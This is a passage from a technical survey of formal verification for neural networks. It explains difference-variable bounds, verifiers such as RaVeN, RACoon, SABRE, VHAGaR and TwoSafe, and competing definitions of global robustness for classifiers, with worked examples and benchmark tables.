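In the last row, Wurm allows arbitrary real numbers as inputs, so the network itself must keep x′ close to x. It does so by computing each coordinate of the shift from an unrestricted number t:

s = 2δ · (ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) − ½).

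The difference of the two ReLUs lies between 0 and 1, so s lies between −δ and δ. Wurm's formula has δ where this one has 2δ, which would cover only half of that range, but the correction does not affect the argument.

The conversions can be chained to turn global robustness into equivalence and then into a classification check, and the final network still contains only two copies of f. A tool that can only check whether one class always scores highest could therefore decide global robustness in principle, but it would have to cover the whole input space of the joined network, and such tools usually handle a small box around one image.

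Another conversion by Wurm expresses the question in the first row as linear conditions on two copies of the network, one receiving x₀ and the other receiving any input near it. For a ReLU network the first copy is unnecessary, because one run gives f(x₀) in advance. If x₀ may also vary, both copies are needed, and the same linear conditions then express global robustness.

### Support in file formats and tools

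Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of VNN-LIB, the verifiers' shared input language, required users to merge several copies of a network into one model file before verification. The merged file differed from the one the finished system would run. Verifiers also could not use bounds from one copy for another, because the file did not mark its parts as copies.

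Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). In a query with several networks, the label "equal-to" marks a declaration that uses the same model file as another. The label "isomorphic-to" marks a network with the same structure as another but different weights, such as a retrained or compressed version. Roy and colleagues expect these labels to make verification much faster but report no measurements.

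A monotonicity query declares f with input A and output B, and a copy with input C and output D. Its assertions describe a counterexample:

- Aᵢ ≤ Cᵢ, and all other entries of A and C are equal;
- Bⱼ > Dⱼ.

If no values satisfy these assertions, the network is monotone. Otherwise the verifier returns a violating pair of values for A and C. The language can also express global robustness and Lipschitz conditions directly, so users no longer need to build a generator or a checker.

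A single assertion cannot mix number types, which restricts comparisons between a network and its compressed version. If one network returns 32-bit decimals and the other 8-bit integers, a user can compare their outputs only in the language's real-number mode. In that mode, the verifier may treat both networks as exact functions and ignore rounding, so a proof may not hold for the networks as they actually run.

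The standard does not require verifiers to support all of these features at once. A tool can declare that it accepts only queries over one network. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered verifier and records the features it reports supporting, so that users can search for a suitable tool.

Ladner and colleagues report that the tools in the 2026 competition handled most version 2.0 benchmarks and fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered an unknown construct. The tools had no such fallback for the monotonic and isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team entered all benchmarks. The developers of ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, listed 14, which did not include the monotonic or isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmarks. Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, merges the network and the specification into a single model, much as Boetius and Leue proposed.

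Older verifiers can still handle several copies of a network if the copies are first joined into one. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues did this with the verifier Marabou and added an approximation of softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

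## Tracking the difference between executions

Bounding two copies of a network separately can lose a lot of precision even when the network is a single ReLU. Suppose the inputs x and x′ both lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Interval bounds place both outputs between 0 and 1, so the verifier can rule out only gaps larger than 1. The true limit is 0.1, because a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Splitting the range of x tightens this bound slowly. With 200 pieces of width 0.01, separate bounds still allow a gap of 0.11.

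A better method gives each neuron a difference variable, equal to its value in one execution minus its value in the other. The verifier then bounds these variables directly, from the input layer to the output layer.

### How a ReLU changes a gap

Let z and z′ be the inputs to the same ReLU in the two executions, and h and h′ its outputs. The input gap is d = z′ − z and the output gap is e = h′ − h. Weighted sums pass gaps on exactly. Both copies add the same bias, so the biases cancel, and the gap after a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the previous gaps. (If the copies had different weights, as a network and its compressed version do, the weights themselves would add to the gap.)

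A ReLU is harder to handle, because e = ReLU(z + d) − ReLU(z) also depends on z. If d = 0.1, e is 0.1 for z = 1, 0.06 for z = −0.04 and 0 for z = −1. Since the slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, e lies between 0 and d. On a plot of e against d, the possible points form two triangles that touch at the origin, one for positive d and one for negative d.

A linear program needs a single convex region. If d runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the tightest such region lies between two lines:

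−l(d − u)/(u − l) ≤ e ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

The upper line rises from e = 0 at d = l to e = u at d = u, and the lower line rises from e = l at d = l to e = 0 at d = u. For l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, e lies between (d − 0.1)/2 and (d + 0.1)/2. At d = 0 the true output gap is 0, but the lines allow any value from −0.05 to 0.05. When l = −u, the region between the lines has twice the area of the two triangles.

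### A layer-by-layer algorithm

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) uses these lines to bound how far perturbing any input in the domain can move an output. Its interleaving encoding connects the two copies of the network at every hidden neuron through difference variables, whereas earlier encodings connected them only at the inputs and outputs.

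Their example network has two inputs between −1 and 1, each of which may change by up to 0.1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

The true maximum change in the output is 0.2. Bounding each copy separately places y between 0 and 1.5, which allows a change of 1.5. With difference variables, the inputs to h₁ and h₂ can each change by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The ReLUs do not enlarge these changes, so the resulting bound on the change in both h₁ − h₂ and y is 0.3.

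This limit is still too high because a change of 0.3 would require x₂ to rise and fall at the same time. A linear program that covers both layers keeps track of this. Let a and b be the changes in x₁ and x₂, and let d₁, d₂, e₁ and e₂ be the input and output gaps of the first two ReLUs. Then d₁ = a + 0.5b and d₂ = −0.5a + b, and the lines for the two ReLUs give

e₁ − e₂ ≤ (d₁ + 0.15)/2 − (d₂ − 0.15)/2 = 0.75a − 0.25b + 0.15 ≤ 0.25.

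In the example, Wang and colleagues relax the last ReLU over the wider range from −0.3 to 0.3, which raises the final bound to 0.275. Their full algorithm would keep the bound at 0.25 because it first computes the range of the ReLU's input gap.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the range of each input and an input gap between −δ and δ.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, cut out a sub-network that consists of this neuron and a few layers before it.
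3. Encode two copies of the sub-network with difference variables, and compute ranges for the neuron's input and its input gap.
4. Use these ranges to relax the neuron's ReLU, and compute ranges for its output and its output gap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the output layer. The largest possible output gap is then a valid ε for global robustness.

Relaxing every ReLU can make the result too loose. The algorithm therefore ranks the ReLUs by the greatest distance between their upper and lower lines and treats those with the largest distances exactly, using binary variables. The number of optimisation problems grows linearly with the number of neurons, and the time to solve each one can grow exponentially only with the number of ReLUs treated exactly.

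Wang and colleagues tested networks that predict a car's fuel consumption and networks that classify handwritten digits. They allowed each input to change by up to 0.001 for the fuel networks and 2/255 for the digit networks. The table gives results for six networks, covering one output of each digit classifier.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Time | Largest change known | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
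| Fuel consumption | 8 | 0.3 s | 0.0583 (exact) | 0.0657 |
| Fuel consumption | 32 | 5 s | 0.0481 (exact) | 0.0673 |
| Fuel consumption | 64 | 50 s | 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| Digits | 1,416 | 4.8 h | 0.347 | 0.578 |
| Digits | 3,872 | 3.3 h | 0.453 | 0.874 |
| Digits | 5,824 | 3.5 h | 0.519 | 1.521 |

Exact methods could only handle much smaller networks. Reluplex took eight hours on a network with 16 hidden neurons and did not finish within a day on 32. An exact MILP encoding took 74 seconds on 32 neurons and did not finish within a day on 64. For the larger networks, the fourth column gives the largest change that an attack found near images in the dataset. On the largest network, the proved limit is almost three times the change found by the attack, and the experiment cannot show how much of the difference is due to a loose proof rather than a weak attack.

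Bounds of this kind can support a larger safety argument. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that follows another car and estimates the distance using a camera and a neural network. By analyzing the controller, they concluded that the car stays safe as long as the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. They then used their algorithm to prove that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568, for all images between a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. The network's worst error on the unperturbed images in the dataset was 0.0730. Together, these add up to 0.1298, which is below the 0.14 limit.

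The figure of 0.0730 was measured on a finite dataset, so an unseen image with a larger error could invalidate the argument. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacked images, the error stayed below 0.14 when the pixels changed by up to 2/255. With changes of up to 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached unsafe states.

### Combining gaps with the ranges of each copy

The two lines hold for every z, but a verifier often knows more about z than that. RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, uses this knowledge to tighten the bounds. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe its rules for each ReLU:

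- If the ReLU is inactive in both executions, the output gap e is 0.
- If it is active in both, e equals d.
- If it is active in only one, e equals z′ or −z, depending on which execution it is.
- If it is unstable in one execution and stable in the other, RaVeN combines the ordinary triangle relaxation for the unstable copy with the exact value of the other.
- If it is unstable in both, e lies between 0 and d when the sign of d is known, and between the two lines otherwise.

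RaVeN applies these rules layer by layer and can track more than two executions. It can require a lot of computation because it keeps linear constraints between the executions at every layer.

### One perturbation for many inputs

Some relational properties involve many executions that share the same disturbance. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every input, such as the pattern on a sticker attached to a camera lens. It is often a more realistic threat than a perturbation made for one image, because an attacker may be unable to compute a new perturbation for each image in real time.

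Given k images, the verifier must find a lower bound on how many the network still classifies correctly when the same worst-case perturbation is applied to all of them. If the images are a random sample, this bound can also be used to make a statistical estimate for the distribution they came from. Checking each image separately gives a valid bound, but it can be far too low.

An image's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means a wrong classification. For example, two images might have margins 0.2 + t and 0.2 − t, where t is a perturbation they share and ranges from −1 to 1. The first margin is −0.3 at t = −0.5, and the second is −0.3 at t = 0.5, so checking the images separately gives a guaranteed accuracy of 0%. But the two margins always average 0.2, so for every t at least one is positive and the network classifies that image correctly.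 The guaranteed accuracy under a shared perturbation is therefore 50%.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, turned this idea into a verifier called RACoon. Suppose the verifier has a linear lower bound aᵢ + Lᵢ · t on the margin of each image i, where t is now a list of changes, one for each pixel, between −ε and ε. It chooses weights λᵢ that are at least 0 and sum to 1. The smallest possible value of the weighted average is

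G = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε · Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢⱼ|,

where Lᵢⱼ is the coefficient of pixel j for image i. If G ≥ 0, no shared perturbation breaks all the images. In the example, a₁ = a₂ = 0.2, the coefficients are 1 and −1, and ε = 1. Equal weights give G = 0.2, because the coefficients cancel. Putting all the weight on one image gives G = −0.8. Any λ₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough for the proof.

A verifier can also adjust the linear bounds to fit the combination. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output h, the line h ≥ αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1, and changing α changes aᵢ and Lᵢ. Older verifiers chose these slopes to raise the bound for each image separately. RACoon uses gradient ascent on G to adjust the weights and the slopes for all the images together, so it can find bounds whose coefficients cancel. The proof is sound even if the search stops early, because every permitted choice of slopes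 and weights gives a valid bound.

In one test with two digit images, separately optimised bounds gave a result of −0.2. Combining those fixed bounds in a linear program raised it to −0.05, but the proof required a value above zero. Joint optimisation achieved this, proving that no shared perturbation could make the network misclassify both images.

RACoon cannot examine every group of images, since 20 images have more than a million non-empty subsets. It first removes the images that pass a separate check. From the rest, it selects up to about ten that came closest to passing and optimises only small groups of them. Ten images give 175 groups of up to three. Each group can also have many combinations of wrong classes, such as 9³ = 729 for three digit images, and RACoon applies joint optimisation to only some of these.

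Finally, it puts all the linear bounds into one MILP that computes the smallest guaranteed number of correct classifications. The binary variables represent conditions on the outputs instead of individual ReLUs, so there are far fewer of them than in an exact encoding.

The table compares guaranteed accuracies on 20 digit images or 10 small colour photographs, averaged over ten random selections. The fourth column shows results from a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues, which computes linear bounds for each image separately and only then uses the fact that the images share a perturbation.

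| Images and training | Largest pixel change | Separate checks | Shared inputs only | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| Digits, trained for certification | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% |
| Photographs, standard | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| Photographs, trained for certification | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |

RACoon took between 2 and 8 seconds for each selection in these four rows. The gains are largest for networks trained to be easier to certify. The samples are small, with 100 images in total in each row for photographs, so the standard network's three-point gain amounts to three images.

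The same method can put an upper bound on how many digits a network misreads in a string when a faulty scanner distorts every digit in the same way. For strings of 20 binary digits and one of the networks trained for certification, checking each digit separately could not rule out 12 errors, while RACoon showed that there could be at most 3.

Banerjee and Singh note that RACoon does not scale to networks trained on large datasets such as ImageNet. It is also incomplete, because it relaxes the ReLUs and never splits them. Later in 2024, *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, by Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, added branch and bound in two forms.

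In "strong bounding", RABBit splits ReLUs across all the copies and repeats the joint optimisation for every case. This gives tight bounds but leaves few cases for each image. If the verifier can solve 1,000 cases for five images and spreads the splits evenly, each image has only about four cases, because 4⁵ is roughly 1,000. In "strong branching", RABBit performs the joint optimisation once, fixes the resulting linear bounds and then splits each image's execution separately. The same total of 1,000 cases now allows 200 per image, but these cases don't benefit from new joint bounds.

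Strong bounding also determines only whether one perturbation can break every image in a group, while the guaranteed accuracy depends on how many images one perturbation can break. Each case has its own linear bounds, and a MILP containing all of them would be too large, so RABBit combines the results of both forms in one MILP of manageable size. Suresh and colleagues report that this gives tighter limits than either form alone or RACoon.

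Training can also make shared perturbations easier to rule out. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) introduces one such training method and reports a guaranteed accuracy of 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for earlier training against universal perturbations. The earlier training relied on attacks, and such training can make a network more robust in practice without making its robustness easier to prove.

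### Splitting on the sign of a difference

RABBit splits on whether a ReLU is active in one execution. For global robustness, Fukuda and colleagues instead split on the sign of d. Their verifier SABRE, published in August 2026, first runs RaVeN on the whole problem. If the bounds are too loose and the suggested counterexample is not real, SABRE picks a ReLU and creates one case with d ≥ 0 and another with d ≤ 0. In each case e lies between 0 and d, so the verifier has to cover only one of the two triangles and can leave out the area between them. A linear program then bounds the output gap in each case, and SABRE splits further where necessary.

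The two-input network of Wang and colleagues shows the benefit. Before any split, the lines limit the increase in h₁ − h₂ to 0.25, although the true limit is 0.2. If d₁ ≥ 0, then e₁ ≤ d₁ and

e₁ − e₂ ≤ d₁ − (d₂ − 0.15)/2 = 1.25a + 0.075 ≤ 0.2.

If d₁ ≤ 0, then e₁ ≤ 0 and the limit is 0.1375. One split therefore gives the exact answer, and exchanging the two inputs gives the same limit for a decrease. Splitting on z₁, the input to the first ReLU in one execution, would leave the bound at 0.25. The case z₁ ≥ 0 still includes z₁ = 0, where a small change can make the ReLU active or inactive and the relaxation is as loose as before.

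The choice of split matters, since splitting on d₂ in the same example does not improve the bound. Solving the linear programs for every split would take too long, so SABRE estimates each split's gain from the dual of the linear program. The dual expresses the bound as a sum of terms that belong to particular neurons. Here, the bound of 0.25 consists of 0.1 from the input changes and 0.075 from the relaxation of each of the first two ReLUs.

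SABRE obtains these terms in a larger network by computing weights backwards from the output to the input. It then estimates how splitting each neuron would change its relaxation and bias terms, and selects the neuron with the largest estimated gain. This takes only a fixed number of operations per neuron. The estimate can be wrong because it accounts for only local changes. In the example, the two relaxation terms are equal, but only the split on d₁ helps.

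SABRE can fail to prove a true property even with unlimited time. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), inputs at most 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.1 apart. If d ≥ 0, the relaxation allows each ReLU's output gap to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. The first gap could then be 0 and the second 0.1, which would change y by −0.2. This cannot actually happen, because the second ReLU is active only where the first is also active. The signs of both differences are already known, so SABRE has nothing left to split. Splitting the individual ReLUs would complete the proof.

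Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. These involved ACAS Xu, two classifiers for digits, one for the CIFAR-10 colour photographs and one for traffic signs. The networks had between 305 and 9,518 neurons. RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE solved 204 more, leaving 498 unsolved. The time limit was 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for digits and 30 minutes to 2 hours for the other images.

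They also tested three other methods. Two split individual ReLUs, one selecting the ReLU with a standard formula for single executions and the other with SABRE's dual estimate. The third splits on differences but selects them at random. The last four columns of the table count the problems solved beyond those RaVeN solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | Single ReLUs, standard formula | Single ReLUs, dual estimate | Random differences |
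|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 44 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 9 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 | 98 | 116 |

Splitting on differences beat both single-ReLU methods on ACAS Xu and the digits even when the splits were chosen at random, so the kind of split accounts for much of the gain on those problems. On the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, random splits on differences did worse than single-ReLU splits, and SABRE depended heavily on its selection method. The comparison excludes RABBit because it handles universal perturbations. The method with the standard formula is used as a substitute, since its splitting strategy is similar.

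CIFAR-10 is the only benchmark on which splitting individual ReLUs worked better than SABRE, and the result depends on how far apart the two inputs are allowed to be. At a distance of 1/256, the two single-ReLU methods solved 16 problems each and SABRE solved 5. At 2/256, they solved 8 and 11, and SABRE solved 10. At 3/256, they solved 4 each and SABRE solved 8. When the inputs are very close, the differences between the two executions inside the network are small, so splitting them removes little error.

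This does not explain why the other image classifiers show no such reversal. Fukuda and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable ReLUs, so each split on a difference improves only a small part of the bound. Another of their experiments, on 45 problems, gives this some support. As the share of inputs that could change rose from 12.5% to 50% and then to 100%, the average number of unstable ReLUs rose from 17 to 83 and then to 406. SABRE's lead over the better single-ReLU method grew from 1 problem to 15, then shrank to 7.

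Fukuda and colleagues also searched for the largest input distance at which each method could prove robustness. On ACAS Xu and the fully connected digit classifier, SABRE often proved robustness at a positive distance when the other methods could not. On traffic signs, it did better than the method with the standard formula on five problems and worse on five.

The word "global" refers to different input domains across these benchmarks. For ACAS Xu, the domains come from the operating ranges in the original benchmark. For the digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, each domain is a box around one seed image, in which every pixel may differ from the seed by at most 2/256 to 12/256 of its range. SABRE compares all pairs of sufficiently close inputs inside such a box, which is more than a local robustness check does, but its proofs for images do not cover inputs outside the box.

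## Global robustness of classifiers

Difference variables bound how much a network's scores can change, but users of a classifier usually care about the predicted class. As noted earlier, requiring the same class for any two inputs at most δ apart would rule out every useful classifier, which can be proved in a few lines.

### Why close inputs cannot always share a class

Suppose that a classifier gives the same class to any two inputs at most δ apart, and assume for now that its domain is a box. Then it gives every input in the domain the same class. To see why, let a and b be any two inputs. The straight line from a to b stays inside the box and can be divided into k equal steps, where k is at least ‖a − b‖/δ. Each step has length at most δ, so its two ends have the same class, and therefore a and b do too.

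For a grey image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1, ten such steps turn any handwritten 3 into any handwritten 8. The argument does not depend on any property of neural networks, so better training cannot avoid its conclusion. The argument also holds on other connected domains, with a path inside the domain replacing the straight line.

If a classifier must assign the same class to any two inputs within δ of each other, it can use more than one class only when the domain consists of pieces more than δ apart. Categorical attributes create such pieces, because no value lies between two occupations. The class must still be constant within each piece, so a change in age or income alone could never change a decision. Any workable definition therefore has to exempt some inputs near the decision boundary.

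### Definitions that leave room for a boundary

In 2017 Katz and colleagues limited how much a classifier's scores may change, rather than requiring the class to stay the same. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that this limit does not capture what users want, which is for the classifier's decision to stay the same. The limit is still useful if the margin, the gap between the two highest scores, is also known. If no score changes by more than ε, the margin shrinks by at most 2ε, so every input with a margin above 2ε keeps its class. But ε is a worst case over the whole domain, so this test can reject many safe inputs. The value of ε also means little by itself, since dividing all scores by 100 divides ε by 100 and changes no decision.

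In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson gave classifiers an extra class that means "not robust here". According to Athavale and colleagues, the network returns this class when the gap between its two highest outputs is below a threshold that depends on the network's Lipschitz constants. Two close inputs may then get different classes only if at least one of them gets the extra class.

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues proposed a definition based on confidence. Softmax turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities by dividing each e^zᵢ by the sum of these exponentials, and the largest probability is the confidence. Their definition requires that if an input has confidence above κ, every input within δ of it has the same class. The definition is one-sided because only one input of the pair has to be confident.

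Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that this is often too strict. If a person reviews every decision with confidence below 80%, a small change that turns a confident "dog" into a "cat" with 60% confidence does little harm. Their two-sided definition counts a pair as a violation only if both inputs have confidence above κ.

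Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin instead of softmax. They look for the smallest margin above which no permitted change to the input alters the class, rather than fixing a threshold in advance.

| Definition | Two inputs at most δ apart violate it if |
|---|---|
| Limited score change | A score differs by more than ε |
| Extra class | They have different classes and neither is the extra class |
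| One-sided confidence | They have different classes and at least one has confidence above κ |
| Two-sided confidence | They have different classes and both have confidence above κ |
| Smallest safe margin | They have different classes and one has a margin of at least the computed value |

A network with one input x and the two scores x and 0 shows how these definitions differ. It predicts the first class for positive x and the second for negative x. With δ = 1.5, the first score changes by at most 1.5, and the smallest safe margin is also 1.5. The one-sided definition requires each class's confident region to be more than 1.5 from the decision boundary, so it holds for κ above 0.82, the confidence at x = 1.5. The two-sided definition only requires the two confident regions to be more than 1.5 apart, so it already holds for κ above 0.68.

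With two classes, margin and confidence determine each other, but with more classes the same margin can give different confidences. In a ten-class network, a margin of 2 gives a confidence of about 0.88 if only one other class has a competitive score, but about 0.45 if the other nine classes are tied.

Every definition with a threshold holds vacuously if no input in the domain reaches the threshold. A proof then establishes nothing about the network's behaviour, so a verifier should also produce an input that reaches the threshold.

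### Confidence on two copies of a network

Athavale and colleagues check the one-sided definition on two joined copies of the network. Their verifier, Marabou, handles only piecewise linear functions, so softmax needs an approximation. If class i has the highest score, its confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(zⱼ − zᵢ)), summed over the other n − 1 classes j.

Let m be the margin. One term in the sum equals e^(−m) and no term is larger, so

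Sig(m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ confidence ≤ Sig(m), where Sig(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

(The paper prints a plus sign before the logarithm, but its error calculation uses the minus.) The verifier works with the lower bound and replaces the curve Sig, called the sigmoid, with straight segments, 35 of them in the implementation. If the segments are never more than η away from the curve, the approximate confidence is too low by at most

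(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2η.

The first term of the error is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ, the verifier must prove the property for all inputs whose approximate confidence exceeds κ minus the error. The soundness theorem also assumes an approximate confidence above 0.5. With ten classes, κ minus the error is below 0.5 even for κ = 1, so the theorem gives no usable guarantee for a digit classifier. Athavale and colleagues limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

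Marabou also cannot express that two classes differ. The implementation therefore runs one query per class, in which the first copy of the network predicts that class and the second does not.

The experiments covered four networks with up to 50 neurons each. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants labeled as good or bad credit risks, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large input distances. A binary search found the 0.75 threshold, to the nearest 0.05, in 45 seconds.

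The networks for income, bar exams and reoffending were robust at all thresholds above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds. This result is less impressive than it looks for the income and bar exam networks, because they have only two classes. Their confidence is therefore never below 0.5, and a proof at 0.5 covers every input except exact ties. By the chain argument, numerical attributes could then never change the predicted class. The networks' accuracies of 77% and 94% are consistent with this, since a network that always predicts the most common class can score well on unbalanced data.

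The same method can check fairness if the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute and are otherwise the same or close. Marabou proved that the German Credit network was fair with respect to gender and age at a threshold of 0.5, taking about 10 seconds for each attribute.

The results were worse for COMPAS, a dataset named after a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For gender, Marabou found counterexamples at all thresholds tested. For ethnicity, it found them at 0.5 and 0.99, and proved fairness only at 0.999, after 171 minutes. The approximation error matters here because the network has three classes. Athavale and colleagues ran the network on the reported counterexample and found a true confidence of 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, with the range in between undecided.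 The proof offers little protection in practice because it covers only decisions the network makes with almost complete confidence.

### Searching for the smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, computes the threshold directly. Besides small changes to every pixel, it supports changes in brightness or contrast, rotation, a shift of the whole image, a black square and an altered patch. A user can also restrict the analysis to one wrong class, such as a 2 misclassified as a 3.

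The definition requires a condition to hold for all images and all permitted changes, which a MILP solver cannot handle as a constraint. VHAGaR therefore searches for the largest margin of any image whose class a permitted change can alter. The smallest safe margin lies just above this value. The MILP contains one copy of the network for the original image and one for the changed image, with a binary variable for each ReLU in each copy.

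While the solver runs, it keeps a lower and an upper limit on the answer. Every successful attack it finds raises the lower limit, and every region it rules out can reduce the upper limit. A user can stop the solver at any time and still get a valid interval. VHAGaR narrows this interval faster in two ways.

**Dependencies between the copies** remove combinations of neuron states that cannot occur. Suppose the change blackens one pixel. A first-layer neuron that does not receive this pixel has the same value in both copies, so its two binary variables are equal. A neuron that receives the pixel with a positive weight can only have a lower or equal value in the changed copy, so it cannot be active there and inactive in the original. VHAGaR passes such relations from layer to layer. Where this fails, it solves small optimisation problems to check whether one copy of a neuron always has the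 larger value.

VHAGaR attacks many images at once to find a good lower limit before the solver starts. An ordinary attack looks for a change that makes the network misclassify a given image, but here the image is unknown too. VHAGaR starts from up to 10,000 images with a wide range of margins. It then adjusts both the images and the changes by gradient steps, to raise the margins of the original images while making the network misclassify the changed ones. If a ReLU has the same state in at least 95% of the successful attacks, VHAGaR also gives the solver that state as a hint.

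In a test of a black patch on a digit classifier with 540 neurons, the basic program still had a wide interval after ten minutes. With both additions, the solver found the exact answer in 72 seconds. Across networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons and a three-hour limit, VHAGaR's intervals had an average width of 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou combined with binary search. VHAGaR is therefore much more precise than Marabou, but the widths don't establish how precise it is in absolute terms, because they are in units of the network's scores, which have no fixed scale.

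VHAGaR covers every possible image, including noise, so the margin it computes also protects realistic images. A much smaller margin may be enough to protect realistic images alone.

### Differential zonotopes

The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues combines the confidence-based definitions with difference tracking, in a verifier called TwoSafe. Its basic building block is the zonotope, a set of points that starts from a centre c and allows movement along fixed directions g₁, …, gₖ, called generators:

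c + e₁g₁ + … + eₖgₖ, where each eᵢ lies between −1 and 1.

A weighted sum turns one zonotope into another without loss of precision. The range of a coordinate is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. If z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5, so it can be written as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e, where e is a new number between −1 and 1. Each unstable ReLU thus adds a generator.

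TwoSafe tracks three zonotopes with shared generators, one for each execution and one for the difference between them. The starting zonotopes must contain all pairs of close inputs and no others. If the second input were the first plus a shift of up to 0.1, it could leave the domain. If the two inputs had separate generators, the information that they are close would be lost. For an input between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, TwoSafe uses

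x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05s, x′ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05s′, x − x′ = 0.05s − 0.05s′.

The shared number p determines a point between 0.05 and 0.95, and s and s′ move each input up to 0.05 away from it. Any two inputs in the domain that are at most 0.1 apart both lie within 0.05 of some such point, so the encoding is exact. Athavale and colleagues call it a halo and checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

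At the output, TwoSafe solves a linear program for each pair of different classes j and k to check whether j can lead in the first execution and k in the second, each by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)). For the one-sided definition, k needs no minimum lead. This threshold follows from the upper bound Sig(m) on the confidence, so every confident input passes the test and the proof is sound. Some less confident inputs may also pass and cause false alarms. The test is still tighter than the one from 2024. With five classes and κ = 0.9, it considers only inputs with a margin of at least 2.2, whereas the older method must include margins from about 1.65.

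If none of the linear programs has a solution, the property holds. Otherwise, TwoSafe runs the network on the pair of inputs from the solution. If the pair is not a real counterexample, TwoSafe halves the range of one generator and repeats the analysis on both halves. Halving the range of p produces overlapping input intervals, from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, and every close pair lies entirely in at least one of them. Cutting the input range at 0.5 would miss pairs with one input on each side.

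The table gives the lowest thresholds that TwoSafe proved within two hours, with the running time in brackets. The tests used thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, except that ACAS Xu was tested only at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99, and the bar exam network only at 0.6.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Distance | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.3 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
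| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The 2024 method proved robustness only for the bar exam network, in about 2 seconds. On the other networks, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples. TwoSafe's main advantage is therefore that it can handle larger networks. On the bar exam network, TwoSafe was 28% to 39% faster for the one-sided definition and about equally fast for the two-sided one.

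The strongest result is for the human activity network, which uses 561 measurements to recognise activities such as walking or standing. The proofs cover the entire normalised input range without any splitting. The network's training included a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. At a distance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample even to the two-sided property.

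The ACAS Xu result is much weaker. It covers only the input box from requirement 1, which is a tiny part of the operating range. TwoSafe also found no input in this box that reaches the required confidence, although it checked only the centres of its zonotopes. The property may therefore hold only because the box contains no such input. The same check found confident inputs for the other three networks.

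### Networks made of logic gates

Another option is to choose a type of network that is easier to verify. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which each neuron is a logic gate with two inputs, such as "and" or "exclusive or". During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible operations, and afterwards it keeps only one. The connections are random and never change.

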